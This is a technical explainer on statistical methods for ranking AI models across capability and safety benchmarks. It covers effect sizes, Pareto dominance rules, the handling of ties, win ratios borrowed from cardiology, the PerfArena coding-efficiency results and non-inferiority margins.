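Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards. Under another reasonable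 statistical model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, which missed the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

Arcuri and Briand argue against the Bonferroni correction because someone who needs an algorithm has to pick one whatever the p-values are, and choosing at random when no difference is significant would waste information. They also worry that the correction gives researchers an incentive to leave out weaker algorithms to reduce the number of tests. Their first argument is good for a buyer who must choose a model. But people who publish a ranking claim that particular models are better than others, and without a correction some of those claims are likely to be false.

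Readers can check such claims only if testers publish enough detail. Miller recommends reporting the standard errors, the number of questions and the number of groups of related questions. For each pair of models, Miller also recommends reporting the difference in scores, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. Draft guidance that NIST published for comment in early 2026 also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. Computing A for ratings or times requires the individual scores, not just an average and its standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, is therefore designed to work from a table of items rather than a pair of averages.

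The most official advice so far comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running several trials per item and calculating in advance how many items a test needs. It also advises testers to check AI judges against human judgements, consider using more than one judge, and state how they combined repeated attempts at an item, because that choice affects what they measure. However, the document mainly covers capability tests. It excludes tests of a model's safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which make up much of the safety side of a mixed suite.

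## How are the effect sizes combined with Pareto dominance?

Two rules combine the A statistic with Pareto dominance. The per-benchmark rule computes A on each benchmark, then applies Pareto dominance to the results. The joint rule applies Pareto dominance first, comparing whole sets of scores and counting how often each model dominates the other. The two rules can rank the same models differently.

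Samuelsen and Glette (2018) published and tested the joint rule in *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*. They did not test the per-benchmark rule, so the case for it is mathematical rather than experimental.

### The two rules step by step

Under both rules, the tester first orients all scores so that higher is better and decides what counts as an observation. The per-benchmark rule then has four steps:

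1. Compute A for each pair of models on each benchmark.
2. Rank model X above model Y if X's A against Y is at least 0.5 on every benchmark and above 0.5 on at least one.
3. Rank Y above X if the reverse holds. If A is exactly 0.5 everywhere, the models are level. Otherwise, leave the pair unranked.
4. Sort the models into successive fronts.

In practice a tester would treat values of A close to 0.5 as ties. The joint rule works on score vectors instead:

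1. For each model, collect vectors that contain one score from every benchmark, such as the results of one run of the whole suite.
2. Compare every vector from X with every vector from Y. Count the pairings in which X's vector dominates and those in which Y's does.
3. Subtract the second share from the first: d = P(X dominates Y) − P(Y dominates X).
4. Rank X above Y if d is positive, preferably only if its confidence interval excludes zero.

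The formula for d is Cliff's delta with "dominates" in place of "is greater than". Samuelsen and Glette credit this substitution to earlier work in software engineering.

Suppose model X scores 70 and 92 on two benchmarks in one run of the suite, and 74 and 88 in another. Model Y scores 68 and 90, then 72 and 85. X's first run dominates Y's first, and X's second dominates Y's second. In the other two pairings, each model scores higher on one benchmark. X therefore dominates in two of the four pairings and Y in none, so d = 0.5. On each benchmark, X wins three of the four comparisons, so both values of A are 0.75. Both rules therefore rank X above Y.

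With the per-benchmark rule, the observations can be single items on one benchmark and whole runs on another, and the results can come from different testers, provided that each tester treated both models alike. The joint rule also requires knowing which scores belong together. A search algorithm produces all its scores in a single run, but AI benchmarks mostly consist of separate items, and there is no natural way to match a coding problem with a harmful request. To get matched scores, a tester can run the whole suite many times or rate each answer on several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

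The probability of dominance is easier to calculate if random variation on one benchmark is independent of random variation on another. *Multi-objective optimisation in the presence of uncertainty* (Fieldsend and Everson, 2005) shows that it is then the product of the probabilities of winning on each measure. One can also recombine scores from different runs, so that ten runs on three benchmarks yield 1,000 vectors, but no new measurements. In the example above, recombining gives 16 pairings. X dominates in nine and Y in one, so d is still 0.5.

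Independence is a reasonable assumption for two finished models that answer separate sets of questions. It is doubtful when one answer receives several ratings, or when the observations are training seeds, because a good seed may raise every score.

### Three models, two rankings

Suppose three models, P, Q and R, are tested on one capability benchmark and two safety benchmarks. One safety benchmark tests how they handle harmful requests, and the other measures how often they mislead users. The A values below are invented, and each is given for the model named first in the pair.

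| Pair | Capability | Harmful requests | Misleading users | Per-benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | P above Q |
| P against R | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Unranked |
| Q against R | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Unranked |

P beats Q on all three benchmarks. R can't be ranked above or below either, because it misleads users less than both but handles harmful requests worse. P and R form the first front and Q the second. A buyer has no reason to choose Q when P is available, and the choice between P and R depends on how much misleading answers matter.

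If the benchmarks are independent and no scores tie, then under the joint rule P dominates Q in 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.264 of all pairings, and Q dominates P in 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.036.

| Pair | First model dominates | Second model dominates | Neither | Joint value d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 0.264 | 0.036 | 0.700 | 0.23 |
| P against R | 0.210 | 0.045 | 0.745 | 0.17 |
| Q against R | 0.095 | 0.143 | 0.763 | −0.05 |

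This gives a complete ranking, in the order P, R, Q, even though at least 70% of the pairings in every row are undecided. That share tends to grow as a suite gets more benchmarks. The joint rule ranks P above R despite P's worse record on misleading users, and R above Q despite R's worse record on harmful requests.

### How a capability lead makes up for a safety deficit

Under the joint rule, a model gets credit for a pairing only if it does at least as well as the other model on every benchmark. Undecided pairings are dropped, so the ranking depends on which model dominates more often, even though neither does so often. To dominate P, R has to win on capability as well as on both safety benchmarks. It wins on capability only a quarter of the time, so it can dominate P in at most a quarter of pairings, however badly P does on safety.

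With k independent benchmarks and no ties, the joint value is

d = A₁A₂…Aₖ − (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)…(1 − Aₖ)

If every A lies strictly between 0 and 1, we can divide the first product by the second. The joint value is positive exactly when

[A₁/(1 − A₁)] × [A₂/(1 − A₂)] × … × [Aₖ/(1 − Aₖ)] > 1

or, taking logarithms, when the sum of log(Aᵢ/(1 − Aᵢ)) over all benchmarks is above zero. Medical statisticians call the ratio A/(1 − A) the "win odds", a term that *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* (2026) defines in the same way. The sign of the joint value thus depends on a sum in which a large positive term can cancel a negative one.

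| Pair | Capability odds | Harmful requests odds | Misleading users odds | Product | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 4.00 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 7.33 | 1.99 |
| P against R | 3.00 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 1.54 |
| Q against R | 0.82 | 1.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | −0.41 |

P's odds against R on the first two benchmarks multiply to 7, so its odds on misleading users could fall to 1 to 7 before R drew level. That is an A of 0.125, which means P would do worse than R in seven out of eight comparisons on that benchmark. Even if the two models were equal on harmful requests, P's capability lead alone would make up for an A as low as 0.25 on misleading users. A model is ruled out from dominating by a single benchmark only if its A there is exactly 0, meaning it always loses.

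With two benchmarks the compensation is even plainer. The product A₁A₂ cancels, which leaves

d = A₁ + A₂ − 1

This equals the average of the two Cliff's deltas as long as there are no ties, whether or not the benchmarks are independent. The rule therefore gives each benchmark a weight of one half, even though it seems to avoid weights.

How much a lead on one benchmark offsets a deficit on another also depends on the benchmarks' lengths if each observation is a whole run. For example, one model might score 95% to another's 90% on a capability test, but 90% to the other's 95% on a safety test. If the capability test has 1,000 items and the safety test has 100, the A values are about 0.99999 and 0.09, so d is about 0.09 and the more capable model ranks higher. If the lengths are swapped, d is about −0.09 and the safer model ranks higher. The per-benchmark rule leaves the pair unranked in both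 cases.

Under independence and without ties, the joint rule never contradicts the per-benchmark rule, because if every A is at least 0.5 and at least one is higher, no logarithm is negative and the sum is positive. The only difference is that the joint rule can also order pairs that the per-benchmark rule leaves unordered. With one score per model on each benchmark, both rules reduce to ordinary Pareto dominance.

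If the benchmarks are not independent, the rules can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model S always gets the same three scores, and model T runs the suite seven times. In six runs T beats S on exactly two of the three benchmarks, with each pair of benchmarks coming up twice. In the seventh run T loses on all three. T wins four of the seven runs on each benchmark, so each A is 0.57 and the per-benchmark rule ranks T higher. But T never dominates S, and S dominates T once, so d is −0.14. The separate A values can't show that T sometimes loses on every benchmark at once, which may be worth knowing if such a run is especially harmful.

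A joint value is also harder to interpret than an ordinary delta. Samuelsen and Glette's table shows that a value of 0.5 can come from 75% wins and 25% losses, or from 50% wins, 50% draws and no losses. A value of zero can come from two identical models, or from two models that each always beat the other on at least one measure. Reporting each model's chance of dominating the other, along with the undecided share, removes this ambiguity. The usual labels for a small, medium or large delta don't apply to joint values, because they assume a single measure.

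### The experiment with walking robots

Samuelsen and Glette wanted to find good settings for MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that looks for many different solutions instead of a single best one. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best solution found for each cell. Here the solutions were ways of walking for simulated robots, and the grid's axes were forward speed and turning rate, so a full grid would give a robot a repertoire of movements.

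A run can succeed in *coverage*, the share of cells it has filled, and in *precision*, the average quality of the solutions in those cells. Samuelsen and Glette varied the resolution of the grid (5×5, 7×7 or 9×9 cells), the size of the random mutations that produce new solutions (five values), and whether a mutation alters all of a solution's parameters or only some. They used four robots, three with four legs and one with six, and each run evaluated 20,000 walks.

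The paper reports 240 combinations with 12 runs each, but the values it lists multiply to only 120. Labels such as "all-hard" and "some-soft" suggest that the list omits another variation in the mutations. Twelve runs per combination is few by Arcuri and Briand's standards, but each comparison between two settings pooled many combinations.

For each pair of values of a setting, Samuelsen and Glette computed the joint value with coverage and precision as the objectives. They bootstrapped 99% confidence intervals and treated a difference as significant if the interval excluded zero. Coarser grids did better. The 5×5 grid beat 7×7 by 0.172 and 9×9 by 0.264, and 7×7 beat 9×9 by 0.147, all with margins of error below 0.06. Altering only some parameters scored 0.046 lower than altering all, but the margin of error was 0.056, so the difference could be due to chance.

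The results for mutation size are more informative. A positive number means that the value at the start of the row did better.

| Mutation size | Against 0.05 | Against 0.1 | Against 0.2 | Against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.236 | | | |
| 0.2 | +0.393 | +0.180 | | |
| 0.4 | +0.337 | +0.260 | +0.130 | |
| 0.8 | +0.153 | +0.089 | −0.006 | −0.131 |

All of these differences are significant except the one between 0.8 and 0.2, so mutation size 0.4 ranks first, followed by 0.2 and 0.8 together, then 0.1, then 0.05. However, the differences don't fit a single scale. Although 0.2 and 0.8 tie, 0.2 beats 0.05 by 0.393 and 0.8 beats it by only 0.153. Large mutations raise coverage and tend to lower precision, so a run with 0.8 and a run with 0.05 will often each win on one measure, and such pairings count for neither.

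When Samuelsen and Glette plotted average coverage against average precision, sizes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 formed a clear Pareto front, meaning none was better than another on both measures. The joint rule still ranked 0.4 first. Under the two-benchmark formula, leaving ties aside, 0.4 gained more from its consistent lead over 0.2 in coverage than it lost in precision, and it gained more over 0.8 in precision than it lost in coverage. Someone who cares mainly about coverage might still prefer 0.8, and Samuelsen and Glette recommend using the plot to choose a setting that suits the application.

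They conclude that the joint rule reproduced what conventional box plots showed and separated settings better where there was a trade-off. The agreement with the box plots is good evidence that the calculation gives sensible results. The experiment had no outside standard for judging the trade-offs, such as how useful each repertoire was in practice, so we can't tell from it whether 0.4 was the best choice. It also had only two objectives, both measured in the same run, which is a much easier case than a suite of unrelated AI benchmarks.

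### Why the Mann-Whitney test does not carry over

On a single measure, ranks are enough to compute both A and the Mann-Whitney test. Samuelsen and Glette note that neither the U statistic nor the test extends to the joint rule, because Pareto dominance doesn't put the observations in a single order.

Treating undecided pairs as ties doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. For example, among the score vectors (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the third is undecided against both of the others, so it would have to share a rank with each. But (2, 2) dominates (1, 1), so those two need different ranks.

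The shortcut through ranks fails, but there is an older substitute for it. In *Novel Methods for Multivariate Ordinal Data*, Wittkowski (2003) describes a method first developed in 1998 to assess people's overall risk of HIV infection from several kinds of behaviour. Researchers knew that more of each behaviour meant more risk, but not how to weight one against another. In *Towards Novel Nonparametric Statistical Methods and Bioinformatics Tools*, Wittkowski (2007) explains how to score such data using only pairwise comparisons. Each observation's score is the number of others it dominates minus the number that dominate it. In 2004, Wittkowski and colleagues applied this approach to the severity of psoriasis, using measures such as the thickness of the skin's outer layer.

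We can compute the joint value, d, from these scores. If we pool the vectors from two models and add up the scores of the first model's vectors, the comparisons within that model cancel out, since every win for one of its vectors is a loss for another. The sum is therefore the number of pairings in which the first model dominates minus the number in which the second does. Dividing it by the total number of pairings, mn, gives d. In the earlier example, X's two vectors score +1 each, so d is 2/4 = 0.5, as before.

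Wittkowski points out that the computation grows with the square of the number of observations. Even so, 1,000 runs of each of two models require only a million comparisons. An earlier version of the method had to consider every possible ordering of the data, and the number of orderings grows with the factorial of the sample size.

As the odds calculation shows, counting dominations sets a trade-off rate between the measures, even though nobody chose it. Wittkowski calls the resulting scores "intrinsically valid" because they need no weights chosen to fit a sample, but that claim is too strong if a score is used as an overall verdict.

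Significance tests also exist for partially ordered data. Rosenbaum (1991), in *Some Poset Statistics*, describes a family of statistics that includes a generalisation of Wilcoxon's rank sum. *Rank tests from partially ordered data using importance and MCMC sampling methods* (2016) carries out exact rank tests by computer simulation and confirms Rosenbaum's results on lead absorption in the children of battery factory workers. A permutation test is a simple option for the joint rule. It shuffles the model labels among the vectors many times, recomputes d each time, and counts how often the result is at least as far from zero as the real value. Shuffling whole vectors keeps scores from the same run together.

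Comparing AI models by counting dominations also predates the 2018 paper. *S-Race* (2013) is a method for choosing among machine learning models on several objectives at once. It uses a sign test to detect whether one model dominates another, corrects for the number of tests, and stops testing a model once there is enough evidence that it is inferior.

No later application of Samuelsen and Glette's method appears to have been published. In newer work on the same problem, *Center-Outward q-Dominance*, Van der Laag, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter relation between sets of score vectors, which implies strong stochastic dominance. Under strong stochastic dominance, anyone who prefers higher scores would choose the same model, whatever trade-offs they were willing to make. They also derive how many observations the test needs to control false alarms, and use the method to compare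 seven programs that tune machine learning models. Where strong stochastic dominance holds, the better model has an A of at least 0.5 on every benchmark and a joint value of at least zero. It can't hold for P and R, since P has an A of only 0.40 on misleading users.

### Separate objectives or repeated instances?

Samuelsen and Glette did not treat everything they measured as an objective. They required a setting to do at least as well on both coverage and precision, but they did not require it to do so on all four robots. They compared runs only within the same robot, computed a joint value for each group of comparable runs, and averaged the results:

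average d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_G) / G

G is the number of groups, and each group counts equally. The robots were repeated instances of one task, and a setting's good result on one robot could make up for its poor result on another.

An AI evaluator has to make the same distinction, and the choice can determine the ranking. In the example of P, Q and R, suppose the evaluator treats the two safety benchmarks as repeated instances of a single objective and averages their A values.

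| Pair | Capability | Safety (average) | Per-benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 0.80 | 0.575 | P above Q |
| P against R | 0.75 | 0.55 | P above R |
| Q against R | 0.45 | 0.475 | R above Q |

The per-benchmark rule now produces a complete ranking of P, R, Q, the same as the joint rule did. No model has changed. P's tendency to mislead users more than R has disappeared into an average with its better handling of harmful requests. (Averages of A can also produce circular rankings, though they don't here.)

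Averaging effect sizes across two benchmarks is justified if a gain on one makes up for a loss on the other. Two sets of harmful requests written by different testers can plausibly be treated as one objective, because both sample the same behaviour. Harmful requests and misleading answers are better treated as separate objectives, because refusing to help a criminal does not make up for misleading an honest user.

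Languages are a closer parallel to the robots. If a tester measures harmful answers and needless refusals in seven languages, the two measures can be the objectives and the languages can be the instances. But a company that plans to use the model only in Hindi should not let a good average in the other six languages offset poor results in Hindi.

Averages over instances can hide exceptions. In the robot experiment, the 5×5 grid came first overall, but its coverage was especially poor on one of the four robots. Publishing the value for each instance beside the average would let readers see such cases.

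The robot experiment had a third measure, reliability, which is coverage multiplied by precision. Samuelsen and Glette left it out because it could not affect the joint rule. A run that is at least as good on both coverage and precision is also at least as good on their product. For the same reason, an overall index that averages other benchmarks in the suite cannot affect the rule.

Under the per-benchmark rule, however, adding such an index can change the result. Suppose a rival's scores are fixed, and a model's scores on two benchmarks differ from them by +1 and −10 points in the first run, −10 and +1 in the second, and +1 and +1 in the third. The model beats the rival in two of the three runs on each benchmark, so it ranks higher. But its average across the two benchmarks is higher than the rival's in only one run, so including that average as a third benchmark would leave the pair unranked.

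These choices can add or remove a place in the ranking, so evaluators should make them before seeing the results. The developer of P would gain from merging the two safety benchmarks, and the developer of R would gain from keeping them separate.

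## What do ties do to the ranking?

The A statistic counts every tie as half a win, and a tie band also treats small differences as ties. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the models tied. Ties can arise in four situations, and each calls for a different response.

| Situation | Example | What would separate the models |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are equal | Both answers get a "pass" | A finer scale |
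| Both models are at the ceiling | Both pass almost every item | Harder items |
| The difference is too small to matter | 95.0% against 94.8% on a huge test | More items, but nobody needs to know |
| There is too little data to tell | 95% against 90% on 20 items | More items |

Equal scores often result from a coarse scale. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested how 18 models respond to biological research prompts. Nine partly complied with requests for knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which a refused-or-not score can't detect. Two models can therefore tie on refusals while providing different amounts of information.

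Many benchmarks are also saturated, meaning that scores have bunched up at the top. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looked at four datasets in HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks, that might measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 had high or very high saturation.

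People often confuse the last two situations in the table because a significance test that finds no difference doesn't distinguish them. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 percentage points, and the developers had decided to ignore gaps within 10 points. Having too little data is a more common problem. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 public comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. About 71% of them had too little data either to detect a difference or to show that it was under two points.

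### An A of 0.5 can hide many differences

A is 0.5 when two models tie on every item. It is also 0.5 when they never tie and each wins half the time.

| Wins | Ties | Losses | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |

The middle row is close to a real case. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so the paired A is exactly 0.5 even though a third of the results changed. Singh cautions that an exact balance is easier to reach by chance on a small test, and that this model came from an older and noisier group. In the typical comparison with equal accuracy, about 7% of items changed.

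Someone replacing one model with the other would want to know this, especially on a safety benchmark, where the 34 new failures may involve requests that the old model handled well. Evaluators should therefore report the shares of wins, ties and losses alongside A. A can be calculated from these shares, but different combinations of them can give the same value.

### A fivefold difference at the ceiling

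Suppose model H passes 99.8% of the items on a safety benchmark and model J passes 99.0%, so J fails five times as often. H wins 0.998 × 0.010 = 0.998% of pairwise comparisons, loses 0.990 × 0.002 = 0.198%, and ties the other 98.8%. H's A is therefore 0.504, barely above the 0.5 that indicates no difference.

The win ratio, a measure used in medical statistics, is much more sensitive to ties. It is the number of wins divided by the number of losses, with ties left out, and here it is 5.04. The table compares it with three measures that keep the ties, where W, T and L are the shares of wins, ties and losses. The last column uses TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart valve repair, in which 37% of comparisons between a treated and an untreated patient were wins, 38% ties and 25% losses.

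| Measure | Formula | No difference | H against J | Heart valve trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | W + ½T | 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.56 |
| Net benefit | W − L | 0 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Win odds | (W + ½T) / (L + ½T) | 1 | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| Win ratio | W / L | 1 | 5.04 | 1.48 |

Net benefit is another name for Cliff's delta. For unpaired pass/fail results, the win ratio equals the odds ratio that Arcuri and Briand recommend.

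All four measures favour H, because each is above its "no difference" value exactly when wins outnumber losses. Under the per-benchmark rule without a tie band, an A of 0.504 stops J from dominating H. But if an evaluator ignores any A below 0.56, the usual cut-off for a small effect (a gap of 12 percentage points on pass/fail items), J ties with H on safety and would dominate H with a clear lead in capability.

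The joint rule has this problem even without a tie band if each observation is a single item. Suppose the two benchmarks are independent, and J wins a share c of the capability comparisons, with no ties. J dominates when it wins on capability and doesn't lose on safety, which has probability c × (1 − 0.00998). H dominates with probability (1 − c) × (1 − 0.00198). J is therefore more likely to dominate whenever c is above about 0.502, even though it fails five times as often as H. If each safety observation were a run of 1,000 items instead, H's A on safety would be about 0.99, and J would hardly ever dominate.

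### Keeping ties or dropping them

Medical researchers disagree about how to treat ties. In heart trials, they typically compare two patients by who lived longer, and use hospital admissions only to break ties. When most patients stay alive and out of hospital, most comparisons still end in ties.

Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, argue that the win ratio exaggerates a treatment's benefit because it drops ties. They prefer the win odds in most cases. In the PARADISE-MI heart attack trial, 71% of comparisons were ties, and the win ratio was 1.17 while the win odds were 1.05.

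Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, don't recommend the win odds, which they say lack insight. They would report the win ratio together with the net benefit, so that readers see both a relative and an absolute effect. In the PARTNER trial, which had few ties (12%), the win ratio was 1.87 and the net benefit was 26.8 percentage points. In EMPEROR-Preserved, with 75.6% ties, the win ratio was still 1.25, but the net benefit was only 1.9 points. (The published win ratio and share of ties imply about 2.7 points, which is still small.)

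*Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) compares the win ratio to a ratio of two small risks, which can be large even when few people are affected. It adds that significance tests based on the win ratio, the win odds and the net benefit give the same answer in large samples, so the dispute is mainly about how large an effect appears rather than whether it exists.

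Some evidence from language models favours dropping ties. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws depend more on how hard or subjective the question is than on how close the models are in ability. Four rating systems predicted votes 1–3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored draws while updating the ratings. An item that almost every model passes may be similarly uninformative about which model is safer.

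Pocock and colleagues' advice suits the ceiling example best, because neither the win ratio nor the net benefit is enough alone. The win ratio of 5 shows that J fails much more often than H, and the net benefit of 0.8 points shows that the difference is 8 requests in 1,000. The win ratio is also unstable when failures are rare. On 1,000 shared items, H would fail about 2 and J about 10. If no item defeats both models, H wins 10 times and loses twice, a ratio of 5. If J also fails both items that H fails, H wins 8 times and never loses, and the ratio is infinite. The paired A is 0.504 in both cases.

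### PerfArena

The closest current use of these ideas on language models is *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on writing programs in seven programming languages. It measured the efficiency of the correct programs by running time, energy use and peak memory, with lower values better on each. The models worked on two sets of problems. LeetCodeComp has 99 short coding problems, which make 693 tasks when each problem in each language is counted separately. CLBGComp has 10 programs that require heavy computation, which make 70 tasks.

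For each task that two models both solved, the ranking compared their programs on each metric. If the values differed by less than the measurement noise, each model got half a win. For running time, the noise was 1.7% on LeetCodeComp and 3.7% on CLBGComp. For memory, it ranged from 0.7% to 9.8% depending on the language.

Rua and colleagues did not compute A for each pair. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every language model a single strength s and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

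sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A model's win probability is its average chance of beating the others, so unlike A for a single pair, it depends on which other models are included. Refitting the statistical model to 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole problems, with a correction for the number of pairs, determined which of the 78 pairs differed significantly. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one metric and significantly worse on none.

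| | LeetCodeComp | CLBGComp |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated on running time | 42 of 78 | 21 of 78 |
| Pairs separated on energy | 39 of 78 | 17 of 78 |
| Pairs separated on peak memory | 0 of 78 | 5 of 78 |
| First front | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash |
| Models that GPT-6 Astra dominates | 11 | 10 |

GPT-6 Astra is the only model in the first front on both sets. This was still true when the researchers resampled single tasks instead of whole problems, which separated more pairs. The win probabilities show that the rest of the front on CLBGComp depends heavily on the tie rule.

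| Win probability on CLBGComp | Running time | Energy | Peak memory | Tasks solved | In first front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 72% | 65% | 100% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 63% | 48% | 97% | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63% | 61% | 43% | 97% | No |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 61% | 58% | 50% | 31% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 53% | 50% | 93% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 31% | 30% | 44% | 34% | No |

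GPT-6 Astra has the highest win probability on all three metrics, so it would be the only model in the front under exact Pareto dominance. GLM-5.3 Flash joins it because GLM-5.3 Flash solved only 22 of the 70 tasks, which left too few duels to show that it was worse. Failing tasks can therefore help a model enter the front, since failures count against it only in a separate pass rate. Adding that rate as a fourth criterion would almost certainly remove GLM-5.3 Flash. A useful precaution is to display the amount of evidence behind each claim next to the Pareto sets, as the model-selection system of Grynets and colleagues does.

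GPT-5.4 mini solved only 24 tasks and also did not lose significantly on running time, even though it won just 31% of the time. It is out of the front only because GPT-6 Astra used significantly less memory. The same is true of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. These three dominance relations depend on memory, the metric with the least evidence, since only five pairs differed in memory on CLBGComp and none did on LeetCodeComp. A developer who doesn't care about memory would have to put Claude Opus 5.5 back in the front.

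The noise band in the duels mattered much less than the significance rule. When Rua and colleagues removed it, more than 98% of pairs kept the same order in the rankings by running time and energy. For memory, where many differences were within the noise, 81% to 85% did. Pocock and colleagues report a similar result from a clinical trial called EMPULSE, in which two patients tied if their symptom scores differed by less than 5 points. Margins from 0 to 15 points gave almost the same p-value.

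### Is a dominated model worse under any weighting?

Rua and colleagues write that a dominated model is "inferior under any weighting of the metrics". This is true of exact dominance. If model a scores at least as high as model b on every metric, then for any weights wᵢ that are zero or more,

w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ ≥ w₁b₁ + … + wₖbₖ

and a is strictly ahead if a metric on which it leads has a positive weight. The proof needs aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every metric. PerfArena's rule requires only that nobody has shown a to be worse, so a may be behind on some metric by an amount that the test didn't detect.

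In the published results, for example, GPT-6 Astra dominates Claude Fable 5.1 on LeetCodeComp even though it trails by 50% to 51% on memory. It leads by 62% to 53% on running time and by 61% to 52% on energy, so Fable 5.1 has the higher weighted average only if memory gets more than 90% of the weight. This hardly matters in practice, because the one-point gap in memory is probably noise and Claude Opus 5.5 does at least as well as Fable 5.1 in all three columns as printed.

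The same reasoning could do harm on a safety benchmark. Suppose H and J answer the same 500 safety items, and H fails one while J fails five others. An exact McNemar test, which calculates how likely a fair coin would be to split those six failures at least this unevenly, gives a p-value of 0.22, so the difference isn't significant. If J is significantly better on a capability benchmark, PerfArena's rule ranks J above H, even though the best estimate is that J fails five times as often. With 1,000 items and twice as many failures for each model, the p-value is 0.04 and J no longer dominates. A short safety benchmark therefore favours a capable but less safe model.

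The familiar statistical mistake behind this is to treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that neither model is worse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result is consistent both with equal performance and with too little data. A significant difference is still a sound basis for deciding which model is better.

### Non-inferiority margins

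Medical trials normally use a non-inferiority test when a new treatment only needs to be about as good as an existing one. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they are willing to accept. The new treatment is non-inferior if the confidence interval for its shortfall lies entirely below that margin. If models are compared this way, too little data makes the interval too wide to pass, so uncertainty no longer helps the model that may be worse.

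With this change, model X ranks above model Y if two conditions hold:

1. On every benchmark, the confidence interval shows that X is not worse than Y by more than the margin.
2. On at least one benchmark, the interval shows that X is better than Y.

Otherwise the pair stays unranked unless Y meets both conditions against X. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a similar but more lenient rule. It credits a method with an "efficiency gain" if the method's results are non-inferior and it uses less of at least one resource, such as computing time, even if it uses more of another.

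The margin can be set on A itself, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it in minutes or rating points. For pass/fail items, a margin of 2 percentage points means requiring an A of at least 0.49. The claim about weightings still holds in a weaker form. If X's A against Y is at least 0.5 − mᵢ on every benchmark i, where mᵢ is the margin for that benchmark, then for any weights that add up to 1, the weighted average of X's A values is at least 0.5 minus the largest margin. Y can be ahead under some weightings, but by no more than the largest margin the evaluator has already accepted.

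In the example with 500 items, J fails 0.8 points more often than H, and the 95% interval for the difference extends to about 1.8 points. With a 1-point margin, J is not shown to be non-inferior, so the pair stays unranked. With a 2-point margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses for accuracy, J passes and can dominate H. A sensible margin for a capability test can therefore be far too wide for a safety test on which good models fail less than 1% of the time.

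Tight margins need a lot of data. Singh calculates the number of shared items as

n = (2.49 × √D / m)²

where D is the share of items on which only one model is right and m is the margin. If the models are in fact equally good, this gives an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. Showing equivalence in both directions takes more items.

| Margin | Items needed on MMLU (D = 14%) |
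|---|---|
| 3 points | 962 |
| 2 points | 2,164 |
| 1 point | 8,656 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. That number depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the test is. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, needs only 749 items for a 2-point margin because a model and its compressed version disagree less often on it. Two unrelated models would probably disagree more often, so comparing them would take more items.

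Models that score near the ceiling rarely disagree, but the margin has to be much smaller. Suppose two models each fail 1% of safety items and never fail the same one, so D is 2%. A margin of 0.5 percentage points then requires about 4,950 items, and a margin of 0.2 points requires about 30,900. If the true failure rates differ slightly, more items are needed.

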